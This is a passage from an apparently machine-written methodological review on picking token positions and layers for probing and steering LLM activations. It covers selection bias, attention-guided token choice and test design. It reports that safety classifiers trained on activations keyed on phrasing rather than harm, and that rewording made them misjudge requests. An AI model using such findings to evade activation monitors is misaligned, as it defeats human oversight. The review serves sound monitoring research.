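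Selection is still worthwhile when the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case that also applies to token positions. If the true accuracies of ten positions have a standard deviation of 6 points and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 8, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 10, and real differences account for 36% of their variance. The position with the highest measured accuracy will score about 15.4 points above the average position, but only 36% of that lead, or 5.5 points, is real. The selected position is still better than most, but its score is 9.9 points too high.

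Published results show the effect. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues report LAT both at the layer chosen on validation data and at the layer with the highest test score. Across three models and three sets of stimuli, the highest test score exceeds the score at the validation-chosen layer by 0.2 to 10.0 points, and by 3.1 on average. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference between the layers, because a tiny validation set from a different source can pick a poor layer. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the same effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer that had appeared to outperform the model's output then scored below it.

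Using the same labels to choose a token position and to report its score biases that score, even though LAT finds its direction without labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) uses the example of prompts to explain that this bias arises even without retraining.

The usual remedy is a separate test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its layer by cross-validation on the training pairs, so the evaluation data plays no part in the choice. When labels are too scarce for a separate set, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction for the selected candidate's score that works regardless of how the candidates depend on one another.

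### Attention-guided token selection

In February 2026, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan proposed a way to choose tokens without testing every combination (*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*). Their goal was to steer models, not to detect concepts.

To find a direction, they used 400 statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half the prompts began with an instruction, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The candidates were the last four tokens before the reply in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, the method gives candidate t the score

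score(t) = the maximum over prompts of A(t, 1) + … + A(t, P),

where A(t, j) is the attention weight from t to the j-th of the P tokens in the instruction. It picks the token with the highest score, so different layers can use different tokens. Four tokens at 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, far too many to test one by one.

Davarmanesh and colleagues compared this method with fixed tokens on 512 concepts in five classes, including "topophiles", people who love a particular place. The table shows success rates in percent for directions found with a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear supervised method.

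| Token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of header | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| End of header | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Blank line | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Attention-guided | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Moving two tokens along the same chat header changed the result for fears from 74.5% to 10.3%. Choosing the best fixed token for each class would average 73.5%, so most of the method's lead over a single fixed token comes from matching the token to the class. The main exception is experts, where the method beat every fixed token by at least 24 points. With PCA, the method averaged 73.8%, compared with 49.1% for the best fixed token.

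The scoring rule needs to be chosen carefully. When Davarmanesh and colleagues took the mean over prompts instead of the maximum, the average fell from 78.2% to 73.1%, and the figure for topophiles from 77.9% to 52.7%. They also replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, which raised the average to 94.8%.

These results don't settle which token is best for detection. GPT-4o judged whether steered answers to five questions per concept showed the concept, and only the best result across several steering strengths counted for each question. If each of six strengths had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 74% of the time. The same scoring applied to every token, so the comparison between tokens is still informative, but the success rates aren't comparable to detection accuracies. The test also can't measure false positives,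 because it includes no texts without the concept.

A direction can also be good for reading and poor for steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues classified choices best at layer 26, but adding the direction from that layer changed the model's preferences most at layers 19 to 22.

The method would also need a different score for stimulus templates, where the stimulus varies and the instruction stays the same. The obvious replacement is each token's attention to the stimulus, though this can reflect the stimulus's topic as well as its honesty. This score could shorten the list of candidate positions before a search on labelled data.

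### Testing the frozen choice

Before looking at any test score, the researcher should write down the template, token, layer, sign of the direction, normalization, pooling rule and threshold. Changing any of them after seeing the test results turns the test set into validation data.

A useful test set includes new wordings of the template and new kinds of stimuli. If the monitor will be used on free text, the same frozen direction and threshold should be tested on it too. Choosing a new layer for each test set would again inflate the scores. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) chooses the best layer for each new subject area and treats the resulting scores as optimistic upper bounds. These bounds can support a negative finding, because a direction that transfers poorly at its best layer would do no better at a layer chosen in advance.

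Both the validation and the test data should include misleading prompts, with different examples in each. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, using neutral validation data alone would usually have led to choosing the last token, but a misleading opinion usually reduced accuracy more at the last token than at the concept word.

Two baselines are necessary. The first is the model's own answer when asked directly about the concept, scored by the margin between "Yes" and "No" with a threshold set on the validation data. The second is a classifier that uses only word counts, trained on the same examples as the reading vector.

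*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows why word counts matter. The researchers trained classifiers on last-token activations to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but a method based on counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. On two other datasets of malicious requests, the activation classifiers recognized between 0% and 43% of the requests.

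Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the phrasing, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as malicious. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the classifiers labeled 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so they had learned the phrasing more than the harm. The paper's main experiments read only the final layer, and another layer might have worked better.

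When word counts alone predict the concept almost as well as the activations do, the dataset cannot show which position captures the concept best. The researcher should then repeat the search on texts that use similar words whether or not they contain the concept.
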